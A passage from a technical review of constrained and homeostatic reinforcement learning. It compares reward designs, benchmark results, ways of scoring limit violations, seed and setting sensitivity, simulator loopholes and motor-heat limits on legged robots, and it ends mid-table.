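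These rewards have an odd property when they are added up. Without discounting, the terms cancel in pairs and leave only D_0 − D_T, the difference between the starting and final distances. An agent that went hungry all day and ate just before the end would score as well as one that stayed near its set point throughout. With discounting, the total over an endless run becomes

$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{\,t-1}D_t$$

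and the agent now earns most by staying close to the set point at every step, with the near future counting for more.

The problem is harder when an agent has to manage several supplies at once. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), each location on a map holds different amounts of several resources, and the agent has an internal store of each resource, with a separate set point for each store. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful runs down its stores of the others.

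Homeostatic agents can become less able to look after themselves as their energy falls. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls this "vulnerability". Its agents can't move, even to reach food, once their energy is below −0.7, although the episode continues until it reaches −1.

Palak's second reward sits between the survival and set-point designs. For a store filled to a fraction x of its capacity, it pays

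$$f(x)=2\Big(\frac{x}{0.8}\Big)-\Big(\frac{x}{0.8}\Big)^2\quad (x\le 0.8),\qquad f(x)=1\quad (x>0.8)$$

and adds the values for energy and water. The curve is steepest when the store is nearly empty. Raising water from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.17 per step, while raising energy from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.05, so a thirsty animal gains more from drinking than from grazing. Palak calls this reward homeostatic, but it is flat above 0.8 and never punishes excess. It therefore can't test whether an agent knows when to stop.

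### Overeating, starvation and exhausted pasture

A test of whether an agent stops consuming a resource when it has enough must penalize both too little and too much. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) includes such a test on a grid with 25 usable squares. In the Food Homeostasis task, the agent earns points for eating but loses points when its food level, which it can observe, is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. In the Food Sustainability task, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and not at all once it is gone. A control task rewards eating and sets no limits.

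Pihlakas tested PPO and two other standard algorithms: DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Each trained for about a million steps, with 100 separate runs per set-up and 100 test episodes after each run. The table shows the best average among three network designs when the layout changed between episodes.

| Agent | Unlimited food | Homeostasis | Food and drink homeostasis | Sustainability |
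|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 | 9.04 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 | 1.91 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 | 4.67 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 | 1.66 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 | 0.64 |

The A2C row provides little evidence about restraint, since A2C hadn't learned to find food even in the control task. DQN had learned to eat almost as well as the hand-written rules but did no better than chance at homeostasis. When Pihlakas kept the layout fixed, PPO and A2C also learned to eat competently, scoring up to 17.77 and 16.00, but their best homeostasis scores were −90.74 and −92.57. DQN's homeostasis score improved most, to −72.91, still far below that of the hand-written rules.

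The homeostasis total combines overeating with starving, which makes it hard to tell which one lowered an agent's score. With fixed layouts, however, two of the three A2C designs averaged −92.75 on food alone, and all three averaged exactly twice that, −185.50, on food and drink. An agent that consumed nothing would produce this pattern, because it would incur the same shortage penalty once in the first task and twice in the second. If an agent overate and went thirsty instead, its total would be exactly double only by coincidence. So these A2C agents probably starved, even though the same designs could find food when eating carried no risk of a penalty. Similarly, the heavily penalised agents in Armament Burden stopped collecting weapons.

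If the algorithms trained on the same totals that Pihlakas reports, none of these results is evidence that reward pulls an agent past a limit. The hand-written rules earned far more by keeping within the range, so the learners failed to find the rewarding behaviour. A harder version adds gold, which the agent can collect without limit, to test whether an open-ended reward draws it away from food and water. The trained agents scored between −183.50 and −174.82 in this version, against −177.25 for random actions. They couldn't manage food and water without the gold either, so their scores can't show whether the gold drew them away.

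The sustainability results come closer to measuring overconsumption. Every trained agent scored below the random one, even though the score in these tests counts only food eaten. Pihlakas explains that the random agent is slow to find food, so the food has time to spread over the map. Skill at eating seems to have lowered scores when food was scarce. DQN ate about twice as much as PPO in the control task, but PPO's best score under scarcity was more than twice DQN's. These totals suggest overconsumption but don't prove it, because they don't include how much food was left at the end. As in the corridor, restraint would have earned more, but an agent can learn this only if it connects an early meal with a later shortage.

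In Palak's pasture, grass grows back by a fixed amount per step however heavily the sheep have grazed, so they can't destroy it permanently. Palak trained five models with each reward and measured how long sheep and wolves both survived, up to 4,000 steps. The homeostatic reward might have sped up early learning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With five models per reward, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It is also plausible that death at zero already teaches the models most of what the extra reward would. After longer training, PPO and two other algorithms did about as well as hand-coded animals. However, survival of both species doesn't show how individuals fared, because many can starve while the population stays stable.

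### Larger worlds where agents do not learn from reward

The largest simulations in which actions use energy involve no reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares with as many as 60,000 agents. Every action uses energy and water, and resting uses the least energy. Agents have a stomach of fixed capacity, lose health quickly if they use more of a critical resource than they have, and reproduce once they have gathered enough material. A child receives a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes. Behaviour changes only because some agents leave more offspring than others, so these are not reward-seeking agents in the sense used here.

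In one world, a beach borders the sea, and agents can drink only in the sea. Some agents wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died there. The material in their bodies stayed on land, where the amount had nearly doubled after 50,000 steps, while the sea could support fewer and fewer agents. On the 256-by-256 map, all four populations without a compass sense were extinct by about 185,000 steps. All four with a compass survived the full 2 million steps and evolved to travel inland to eat and return to the sea to drink. Both kinds of agent could sense their own stores, including water, but those without a compass couldn't tell which way the sea was.

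Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, isolated the same dependence on information with a forager that follows fixed rules. They blurred its sense of direction towards food by increasing amounts. Its expected lifetime barely changed until the blurring passed a critical amount, then fell sharply. An agent can therefore fail to refuel because it senses poorly, even when its rule for when and what to eat is sound.

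*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online society of tens of thousands of agents and has the most detailed accounting of energy. Each agent has energy, satiety and health. Work drains energy and satiety, sleep and food restore them, and productivity drops as they fall. Fan and colleagues write that these variables constrain "reward-seeking behavior", but language models direct the agents, and the agents adapt through planning and memory rather than training on a reward.

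The platform also refuses any action that would take energy below zero, and a refused action uses no time or resources. Before an action reaches the platform, a simulator checks the agent's plan and repairs steps that would fail. Agents in *AIvilization* can't use more energy than they have, so staying within that limit is no evidence of restraint. Similarly, in the world that Bejjani and colleagues built, an agent with a full stomach can't take in more food, so it can't hoard beyond that point whatever its policy. How often agents in *AIvilization* let themselves become tired and unproductive could be informative, but Fan and colleagues emphasise results on prices, wealth and education.

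### Whether free energy makes agents twitch

Trained agents often move in ways that look senseless. An agent that plays the Atari game Breakout, for example, may jerk its paddle back and forth while the ball is nowhere near. A common explanation is that the agent faces no penalty for moving. Evolution tends to remove such habits from animals, because constant trembling burns food they have to replace and might injure them. But when doing nothing and moving lead to the same reward, training gives the agent no reason to prefer doing nothing. Some twitching might even be useful, since an agent that can try actions without penalty may do well to keep trying them.

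The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it implies that movement must use more energy than rest, not just that agents need an energy supply. In Palak's pasture, an animal loses one unit of energy per step whether it walks or stands still. The forager of Sowinski and colleagues also burns fuel at a constant rate. At speed v it sweeps a strip of width 2r, where r is its reach, so doubling its speed doubles its expected harvest without increasing its fuel use. Such a supply makes agents look for food, but it doesn't penalize pointless movement.

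Bejjani and colleagues made resting use less energy than any other action, but their agents still moved a great deal. In an all-ocean world of 512 by 512 squares, 42% of the actions taken by agents that couldn't see beyond their own square were moves, and 40% were eating. With a 7-by-7 view, moving fell to 26% and eating rose to 53%, and the world supported more than twice as many agents. The energy each action used was the same in both cases. An agent that can't see food has to search for it, so much of the movement that looks wasteful may result from poor information.

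Random action selection is another source of erratic movement. The agents in that study choose actions at random, with those their network scores higher being more likely, and the amount of randomness evolves along with the network. PPO also chooses actions at random during training. Such an agent may twitch even when it has learned that staying still is slightly better.

Experiments that include a penalty for movement rarely isolate its effect. In the CRAX tasks with an effort penalty, every method trained with the penalty, so comparing the methods can't show its effect. Pihlakas's food-sharing task also subtracts points for moving, but its total scores combine that penalty with hunger and cooperation. The corridor example predicts that a small penalty would remove movements that don't affect the outcome, while a large one would also remove useful trips, including the trip to the charger.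 To test this, an experimenter could train the same agent with several penalty sizes, keep its vision and the randomness of its actions fixed, and count reversals of direction separately from distance travelled and recharging visits.

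## How the choice of score changes the answer

A single total can hide very different behaviour. Pihlakas's homeostasis score combined overeating and starvation in one number, and an average cost can be the same for an agent that often goes slightly over its budget and one that occasionally goes far over it.

### Frequent small violations and rare large ones

Suppose two robots each run ten episodes with a budget of 25.

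| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each episode | 26 in eight episodes, 16 in two | 15 in nine episodes, 105 in one |
| Average cost | 24 | 24 |
| Violation rate | 80% | 10% |
| Excess cost | 0.8 | 8 |
| Average overshoot when over budget | 1 | 80 |

Both robots pass a test based on average cost. Robot A goes over budget eight times as often, but Robot B has ten times the excess cost. In the last three rows, the excess cost equals the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot of the episodes that go over budget.

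Which robot is worse depends on what the cost stands for. If an engineer has to inspect the robot after every episode with a cost above 25, Robot A needs eight inspections and Robot B needs one. If cost measures heat in a motor, an overshoot of 1 probably does nothing, but an overshoot of 80 may burn the motor out.

A score based on survival ranks the robots differently again. Milosevic and colleagues treat each violation as lowering the probability that the agent carries on, and their score is the probability that it is still going at a randomly chosen time. In a simplified version for whole episodes, where each unit of cost lowers the probability of surviving the episode by about 10%, Robot A scores 0.10 and Robot B 0.20. If the cost of Robot B's bad episode were 1,050 instead of 105, its average cost would rise from 24 to 118.5, but its score would still be 0.20 because it had almost no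 chance of surviving that episode anyway.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found this kind of disagreement in trained agents. Their agents use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which reads a record of past observations, actions, rewards and costs and picks the next action. The network stays fixed during the test, so the agent adapts only as the record grows. One agent, Safe AD, learned by copying the actions of a hand-designed teacher. A second, A-Lag, learned the same way but also has a Lagrange multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. During the test, the multiplier starts at zero and rises after an episode that goes over budget. Because both agents learned by imitation, they are not reward-seeking in the strict sense, but the scoring problem is the same.

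Two of the five tasks put a hidden speed limit on a simulated body, either the four-legged ant or the half-cheetah. The limit is between half and twice the standard one in Safety-Gymnasium, and the agent can find it only by exceeding it. Kwon and colleagues tested each body on 30 limits that did not occur in training. Each limit had 15 trials of ten episodes, and each trial had its own budget between 0 and 15. The average cost is therefore of little use for judging whether the agent stayed within budget, since a cost of 5 is within a budget of 12 but over a budget of 3.

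| Body | Agent | Final reward | Average cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overshoot when over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag, multiplier held at zero | 289.0 | 3.54 | 0.210 | 1.56 | 7 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 | 12 |
| Half-cheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 | 20 |
| Half-cheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 | 13 |

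With the ant, A-Lag goes over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but its violations are about twice as large, so the two have almost the same excess cost. A reader who saw only the violation rate would think A-Lag much safer. With the half-cheetah, A-Lag has a lower average cost and excess cost than Safe AD but goes over budget more often.

With the ant, the multiplier itself makes violations slightly rarer but increases the excess cost by 43%. It may miss the largest violations because A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, whereas a running robot can build up speed that it can't lose immediately. The evidence for a harmful effect is weak, though, because one of the three seeds Kwon and colleagues trained accounts for about 90% of the rise in average cost.

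Published tables often give only an average and a spread, but even these can reveal violations. In one driving task, Brahmanage and Kumar count their policy as safe with an average cost of 0.79 ± 2.10, where the limit is 1. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so if 2.10 is a standard deviation, some results must have been well over the limit.

### Violations during training

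Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far agents in CRAX exceed the budget while they are still learning. They call this cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here C(t) is the policy's average cost per episode after t training steps, d is the budget, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0 means the average cost never exceeded the budget. With a budget of 25, a value of 1 means the overshoot averaged 25 units.

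Tomilin and colleagues calculated this for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each task. On Humanoid Velocity, all four finished within budget, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. FOCOPS barely learned to run, so the fact that it stayed within budget is little evidence of restraint. P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself.

Training lasts 500 million steps of 0.015 seconds each, or about 87 days of simulated time. If each step above the speed limit counts as 1 toward the budget and episodes run to their full 2,000 steps, an average overshoot of 25 per episode adds up to about 26 hours of speeding beyond the budget.

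P3O also learned quickly, outpacing both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, and it had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. PPOLag and PPOPID look similar at the end of training, but PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either of them went over budget, as its controller was designed to do.

Cumulative violation also has a weakness, because it averages cost over episodes before comparing it with the budget. Robot A and Robot B would both score a perfect zero if they kept their average of 24 throughout training. The excess cost that Kwon and colleagues report compares each episode with its budget first, so it would include the episodes in which either robot went over. It could also be tracked during training.

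### How many seeds a comparison needs

Since a training run depends on chance, a published score is an estimate. Tomilin and colleagues tested the precision of these estimates by training eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of every CRAX task. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the average can be estimated from a given number of seeds. The interval extends about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. Beyond five, adding seeds narrows it only slowly.

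Suppose a method has an average cost of 20 and the budget is 25. An interval of ±40% runs from 12 to 28, so the method may well be over budget. An interval of ±22% runs from 15.6 to 24.4, which narrowly supports calling the method safe. The HASARD experiments used five seeds. If their scores vary as much as those in CRAX, the 7% difference in reward between PPO and PPOPID on the easiest level of Armament Burden could easily be due to chance.

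These percentages are averages over tasks that differ widely. In Spider Lift, the interval at two seeds was 382% of the mean. With ten seeds, it was still about 30% in Spider Lift, in the hazard-stepping task and in Point Push, where a rolling robot pushes a block to a goal. Some seeds in the hardest tasks never produce a useful policy, which keeps the average uncertain. A few seeds can also give similar results by chance. In Point Push and the robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, so an experimenter would have had no sign from the early results that more seeds were needed.

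Chance matters most when the score is a pass or a fail. Methods that adjust their penalty tend to finish close to the budget, so small variations decide whether they pass. In Point Goal, where a rolling robot drives to goals past hazards, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and failed, while PPOLag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, passed, and counted as the winner. In a shorter experiment with the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have passed. With ten seeds, intervals on this task are about 5% of the mean, or roughly 1.25 in cost, so a gap of 0.2 is meaningless. CRAX's counts of wins and safe results have this problem wherever several methods finish near the budget.

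### How much depends on the settings

Tomilin and colleagues varied the training methods' preset settings one at a time, with three seeds each, on Point Goal, Point Push and the robot-arm task. PPOSauté, the method that shows the agent its remaining budget, was the most sensitive to these changes. Its behaviour depends on a setting called the budget discount.

| Budget discount | Point Goal reward | Cost | Point Push reward | Cost | Robot arm reward | Cost |
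|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
| 0.99 (default) | 34.6 | 93.6 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.1 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

With a discount of 0.95, PPOSauté exceeds the budget on all three tasks, with costs from 84 to 102. At 0.999 it stays within budget, but its reward on the two driving tasks is slightly negative. This is probably because the discount determines how much later costs count against the budget. At 0.95, a cost 100 steps into an episode counts for only 0.6% as much as the same cost at the start, so the agent can violate the limit later with almost no penalty. At 0.999 it counts for 90% as much. An experimenter who tried only one of these settings would conclude either that PPOSauté ignores limits or that it is too cautious to work.

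The number of seeds makes this worse. In Point Push, PPOSauté's default setting had a cost of 48.4 with the three seeds used in this experiment, but 244.3 with the ten used in the main experiment.

The costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS hardly depended on the settings. On the two driving tasks, these costs stayed within about 1.5 units of the budget in all but one configuration. The three methods' rewards varied much more, particularly in Point Push. PPO and the methods built on it have a clip setting that limits how far one update can move the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. This put them well above FOCOPS, which had previously scored higher.

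This affects any estimate of how much reward is lost under a limit. In the main results for Point Push, PPOLag earned 26.6 and PPO 64.5, which suggests that respecting the limit reduces reward by 59%. With the lower clip, PPOLag earned 81.2 within budget, more than PPO earned without any limit. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from poor settings. The true loss is unknown because the experiment did not include PPO with the lower clip. It also left out the speed, height and foot-contact tasks, whose large reward losses may also be partly due to settings.

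### Agents that learn from images

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel colour images instead of exact measurements. The images came from either a camera on the robot or an external camera pointed at it. Only three tasks gave usable results, all with the small rolling robot: Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle. In Point Circle, the robot circles a fixed point without leaving the permitted area.

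Every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with exact measurements, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. Results varied more between seeds, and the methods that use the cost signal gave up reward without reliably staying within budget.

In these runs, an agent can go over budget because of poor vision as well as weak restraint. An agent that can't tell how far away a hazard is will hit it even if its training strongly discouraged collisions. An experimenter can separate the two causes by using the same method to train one agent on images and another on exact measurements. If only the agent trained on images goes over budget, the penalty was strong enough and the problem was perception.

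### Checks that give a low cost its meaning

A low cost is evidence of restraint only if the limit is binding. Comparison with an agent trained on reward alone usually shows whether it is, provided that agent is competent and the reward alone gives it a reason to do the task. Milosevic and colleagues trained humanoids with simulated muscles to walk with little effort, and set a target speed as one of the limits. Without the limits, the agent would earn the most reward by not walking at all, so they left out the reward-only agent because it would not have shown how an unrestrained walker behaves.

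The experimenter should also publish the score of an agent that does nothing. Without it, inactivity can pass for compliance, as it did in Spider Lift. In Brahmanage and Kumar's comparison on a swimming robot with a speed limit, a method called CCAC had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of −0.08. The zero cost means little, because a robot that stays in place can't exceed a speed limit. Violation rates can mislead in the same way. In a grid task with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, Kwon and colleagues found that a method called CDT exceeded its budget least often, in 10.8% of episodes, but it almost never found the goal.

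Plots of an agent's movements show how it kept its cost low. Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two agents in single episodes of Point Goal. PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31. In the hardest version of Point Circle, PPO spent the whole episode outside the permitted area, while CRPO followed a tighter circle inside it. One episode can't establish how often an agent behaves this way, but it can rule out inactivity. For limits on the body, the equivalent is a plot of speed or force over time. Milosevic and colleagues plotted walking speed, foot force on the ground and lower-back torque against their limits. Such a plot distinguishes a brief peak at every footfall from a long overload, which may do more damage at the same total cost.

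The last check is to change the limit, because an agent that always runs at two metres per second complies with a limit of 2.5 by coincidence and would break a limit of 1.5. When Tomilin and colleagues gave PPOLag other budgets in CRAX, they trained a new policy for each, which tests the training method rather than whether a trained policy can adjust. Kwon and colleagues changed both the speed limit and the budget without retraining. They also compared agents trained on records with varied budgets to agents trained only on records with the largest budget. In the grid task, training on the single budget raised the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag, and both earned less reward.

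A hidden limit makes this test harder to pass because the agent has to break the limit to find it. For both the ant and the half-cheetah, costs fell sharply after the first episode. Later episodes therefore need a separate score, since an average over all ten mixes the search for the limit with the agent's behaviour after that search.

### Loopholes in the simulator and the cost detector

All these checks assume that the simulated physics is sound and that the cost signal records every violation. Training favours any behaviour that raises reward, including behaviour that works only because of a programming error. An agent that gains speed or energy from such an error may have a cost of zero, and its score then does not show whether a real body could do the same.

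Even a simple rounding of time can create energy. Suppose a simulator moves a springy joint in steps of length Δt, and at each step calculates the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old position. If the joint swings freely at angular frequency ω, each step multiplies its energy by

$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

With Δt = 0.015 seconds and ω = 20 radians per second, the energy grows by 9% per step and more than doubles in ten steps, although no motor has done any work. A policy that could turn this swinging into forward motion would travel on energy that its motors did not supply. It would not violate a limit on motor effort, because the motors would be doing very little. Established physics engines use better rules than this one, but those rules are still approximations.

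*CRAX* documents no agent that exploited a physics error, but one of its rules guards against something similar. The rule ends the rolling robot's episode if its height leaves a narrow range, in case the simulation launches it off the ground. A robot in the air could pass over obstacles it was supposed to drive around.

The cost detector can also miss violations when the physics is perfectly accurate. Several of CRAX's detectors measure something slightly different from the limit they represent:

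- The low-ceiling task measures the height of the humanoid's centre of mass. The head of a crouching robot is usually higher than that, so a robot with zero cost could still hit a real ceiling at the stated height.
- The robot-arm task checks a set of separate points along the arm, so a part of the arm between two of these points can touch a hazard without any cost.
- The speed task charges the same amount for every step above the limit, however fast the robot is going. An agent that spends its 25 permitted steps at a sprint has the same cost as one that is barely speeding.
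- In the speed and foot-contact tasks, a fall ends the episode, and no more cost can build up. The hazard-stepping task adds a cost for falling, which makes this less attractive.

These gaps can distort an agent's score even if the agent doesn't exploit them. A humanoid that has simply learned to crouch may keep its centre of mass below one metre and its head well above that.

An experimenter can look for such problems by measuring the limit in a second way, such as recording the height of the head as well as the centre of mass. For energy, the motors' work should account for any energy the body gains beyond what gravity or another outside force supplies. Running the finished policy with shorter time steps, or in a different physics engine, would show whether its success depends on one simulator's errors. Tomilin and colleagues' comparison of CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium doesn't test this,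 because they trained a separate agent in each. Similar scores show that agents can learn the task equally well in both simulators, but either agent might still fail in the simulator it wasn't trained in.

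## Evidence from real robots

A physical robot can't gain energy from a rounding error, but it has complications that the simulated tasks leave out. A motor can deliver only so much torque (turning force), and it heats up as it works. Joints have mechanical stops. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load and as the charge runs down, which lowers the motors' top speed. A low-level controller usually sits between the policy and the motors, and it may reduce an unsafe command or switch the robot off. The Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C.

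These safeguards protect the robot but make its behaviour harder to interpret. The robot may stay within a limit because its policy learned to, or because a safeguard stopped it.

### Learned compliance and enforced limits

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained policies for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exert more than 3 newton metres (Nm). The policy doesn't set the torque directly. Fifty times a second it picks a target angle for each joint, and a much faster controller turns that target into a torque:

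$$\tau = 4.0\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-0.2\,\dot q$$

Here q is the joint's angle in radians and q̇ is its speed. A joint at rest 0.7 radians from its target gets a request for 2.8 Nm, and one at rest 2 radians away gets a request for 8 Nm. If the motor's electronics capped requests at 3 Nm, the measured torques would be 2.8 Nm and 3 Nm, and neither would count as a violation.

An experimenter can separate the two by logging the requested torque before anything clips it. A request for 8 Nm still isn't conclusive, because the training simulator may also have capped torque at 3 Nm. In that case, requests for 3 and 8 Nm produced the same movement and reward, so training didn't discourage the larger request. The experimenter can also raise the cap in simulation, where doing so can't burn out a motor, and see whether the torque rises with it.

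Chane-Sane and colleagues don't say whether their torque figures were requested or measured. The figures sometimes exceed 3 Nm, so a 3 Nm cap can't have kept them low. If a safeguard switches the robot off, counting the shutdowns is enough. A robot that walks until overheating shuts it down has not learned to stay within its heat limit, even if no motor ever exceeds the shutdown temperature.

### One cost for each limit

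Engineers usually train walking robots on a reward with ten or more terms, several of which are penalties that stand in for physical limits. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) reduced the reward to three terms (following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly) and expressed the limits as eleven constraints, each with its own cost and threshold. For joint angle, joint speed and torque, the cost at each step is the share of joints outside their permitted range, and its average must stay below 0.025.

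Instead of a Lagrange multiplier, the method adds a logarithm for each limit to the quantity that the policy maximises:

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k-C_k(\pi)\big)$$

J is the expected reward, C_k is the expected cost for limit k, d_k is the budget for that limit, and t is a setting. As C_k approaches d_k, the logarithm falls without bound. The penalty per unit for a small increase in C_k is 1/(t(d_k − C_k)), so it doubles whenever the remaining margin halves.

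The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over budget, as an untrained policy usually is. Kim and colleagues therefore give each update a temporary budget slightly above the policy's current cost. The barrier pushes the cost down, so the next temporary budget is lower, and this continues until the real budget applies. With t set to 1,000, the barrier was too weak to keep unwanted body movement within its limit of 0.35, and the movement averaged 0.45. With t set to 10, every cost ended well below its limit.

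Kim and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg, then ran controllers on two real robots. They collected about 25 minutes of sensor data from one of the two, a four-legged robot called Raibo, on a hiking route and a campus route.

| Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
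| Joint speed | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Joint torque | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The robot stayed within all three limits. Its torque cost was twice that in simulation, but both were small, and the simulated terrain differed from the outdoor routes.

These numbers look small partly because of how violations are counted. Raibo has twelve joints, so one joint over its torque limit adds only 1/12 to the cost. A cost of 0.002 could mean that some joint was over its limit for up to 2.4% of the time, or 36 seconds in 25 minutes. The budget would allow some joint to be over its limit 30% of the time.

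It is also unclear how hard the limits were to keep. Kim and colleagues note that for some robots the permitted speed range was so wide that even the initial policy stayed within it. They also made a real robot crawl under an obstacle by lowering the permitted height of its centre of mass. However, they checked only angle, speed and torque on hardware, so there is no measured violation rate for posture.

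### Ending the reward when a limit is passed

Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted something simpler to add to existing training code. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, passing a limit creates a probability δ that the agent receives no further reward. The simulated robot keeps walking, and only the reward used for learning is affected. The probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big)$$

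where c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent excess, and p_i is the highest probability that this limit can cause.

Suppose a joint exerts 3.6 Nm, which is 0.6 Nm over the limit, while the largest recent excess is 2.4 Nm and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.0625. Training multiplies the reward from that step on by 1 − δ, or 0.9375, instead of sampling at random. Ten such steps in a row leave 52% of the later reward. As the policy improves and the largest recent excess falls to 0.8 Nm, the same 0.6 Nm excess gives a δ of 0.19, so small violations reduce the reward more late in training.

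Chane-Sane and colleagues call a limit hard if p is 1 and soft if it is lower. Even a hard limit in this sense can be exceeded. Collisions and foot force were hard limits, while torque was a soft limit, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they made every limit hard, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so it received no reward.

In simulation on flat ground, the method exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a version of P3O, and earned 15% more reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested Solo-12 on four obstacles, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four seeds. One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, while another made following it an additional constraint.

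| Obstacle | Success, speed as reward | Time over torque limit | Success, speed as constraint | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

These percentages count any moment when at least one joint is over the limit, so they can't be compared directly with Raibo's. The robot trained with speed as a reward often refused to climb the stairs sideways, which probably helped keep its torque low there. But that doesn't explain the difference on the slope, where both versions nearly always succeeded and one still spent four times as long over the limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues don't report hardware violation rates for joint speed or foot force, or the size of the torque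 violations.

The remaining violations are partly a result of the method. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which uses this method for a legged robot with an arm, points out that the best policy will generally keep breaking a soft limit wherever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. If the agent expects 100 points of later reward, a δ of 0.0625 reduces that by about 6, so a violation that earns 10 is still worthwhile, as it would be under a fixed penalty of 6.

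Later work adapts the strictness to the hardware. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to a spacecraft that must catch a tumbling object, and notes that δ depends only on the worst current violation, so engineers can add limits without retuning the rest. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) ends the episode outright, because too much current triggers a protective shutdown and a hard landing can fracture the machine. It introduces these limits gradually so the robot learns the trick first. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) also ends the episode when a hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second. Ending an episode at its first violation is sensible in training, but it makes a poor measurement because it can't show how many more violations would have followed.

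### Motor heat under a payload

The clearest hardware results concern heat. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured how the Go2's motors warm up. The main source of heat grows with the square of torque, so a hip motor exerting 10 Nm produces about 49 watts and one exerting 5 Nm about 12. Four motors at 5 Nm produce as much heat as one at 10 Nm, so a penalty on total energy treats the two cases alike, even though the single motor is far more likely to overheat.

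Motors also heat up slowly. Ségas and colleagues estimate that 10 extra watts warm a motor by half a degree in 20 seconds, about as long as a training episode, but by about 20 degrees once the temperature settles. An agent therefore has little chance of connecting its gait with a shutdown many minutes later.

Three papers take different approaches to keeping a walking robot's motors from overheating, two of them by overlapping teams at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, let the policy observe motor temperatures and penalised heating above a permitted rate, which shrinks to zero as a motor nears 60 °C. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, kept an ordinary walking policy fixed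 and trained a second network to correct its actions when the motors got hot. Ségas and colleagues did not give the policy any temperatures. They used its recent torques and joint speeds to calculate where each motor's temperature would settle if the robot kept walking that way, and penalised mainly the hottest prediction, which responds within a single stride.

| Study | Robot and task | Trained without temperature | Trained with temperature |
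|---|---|---|---|
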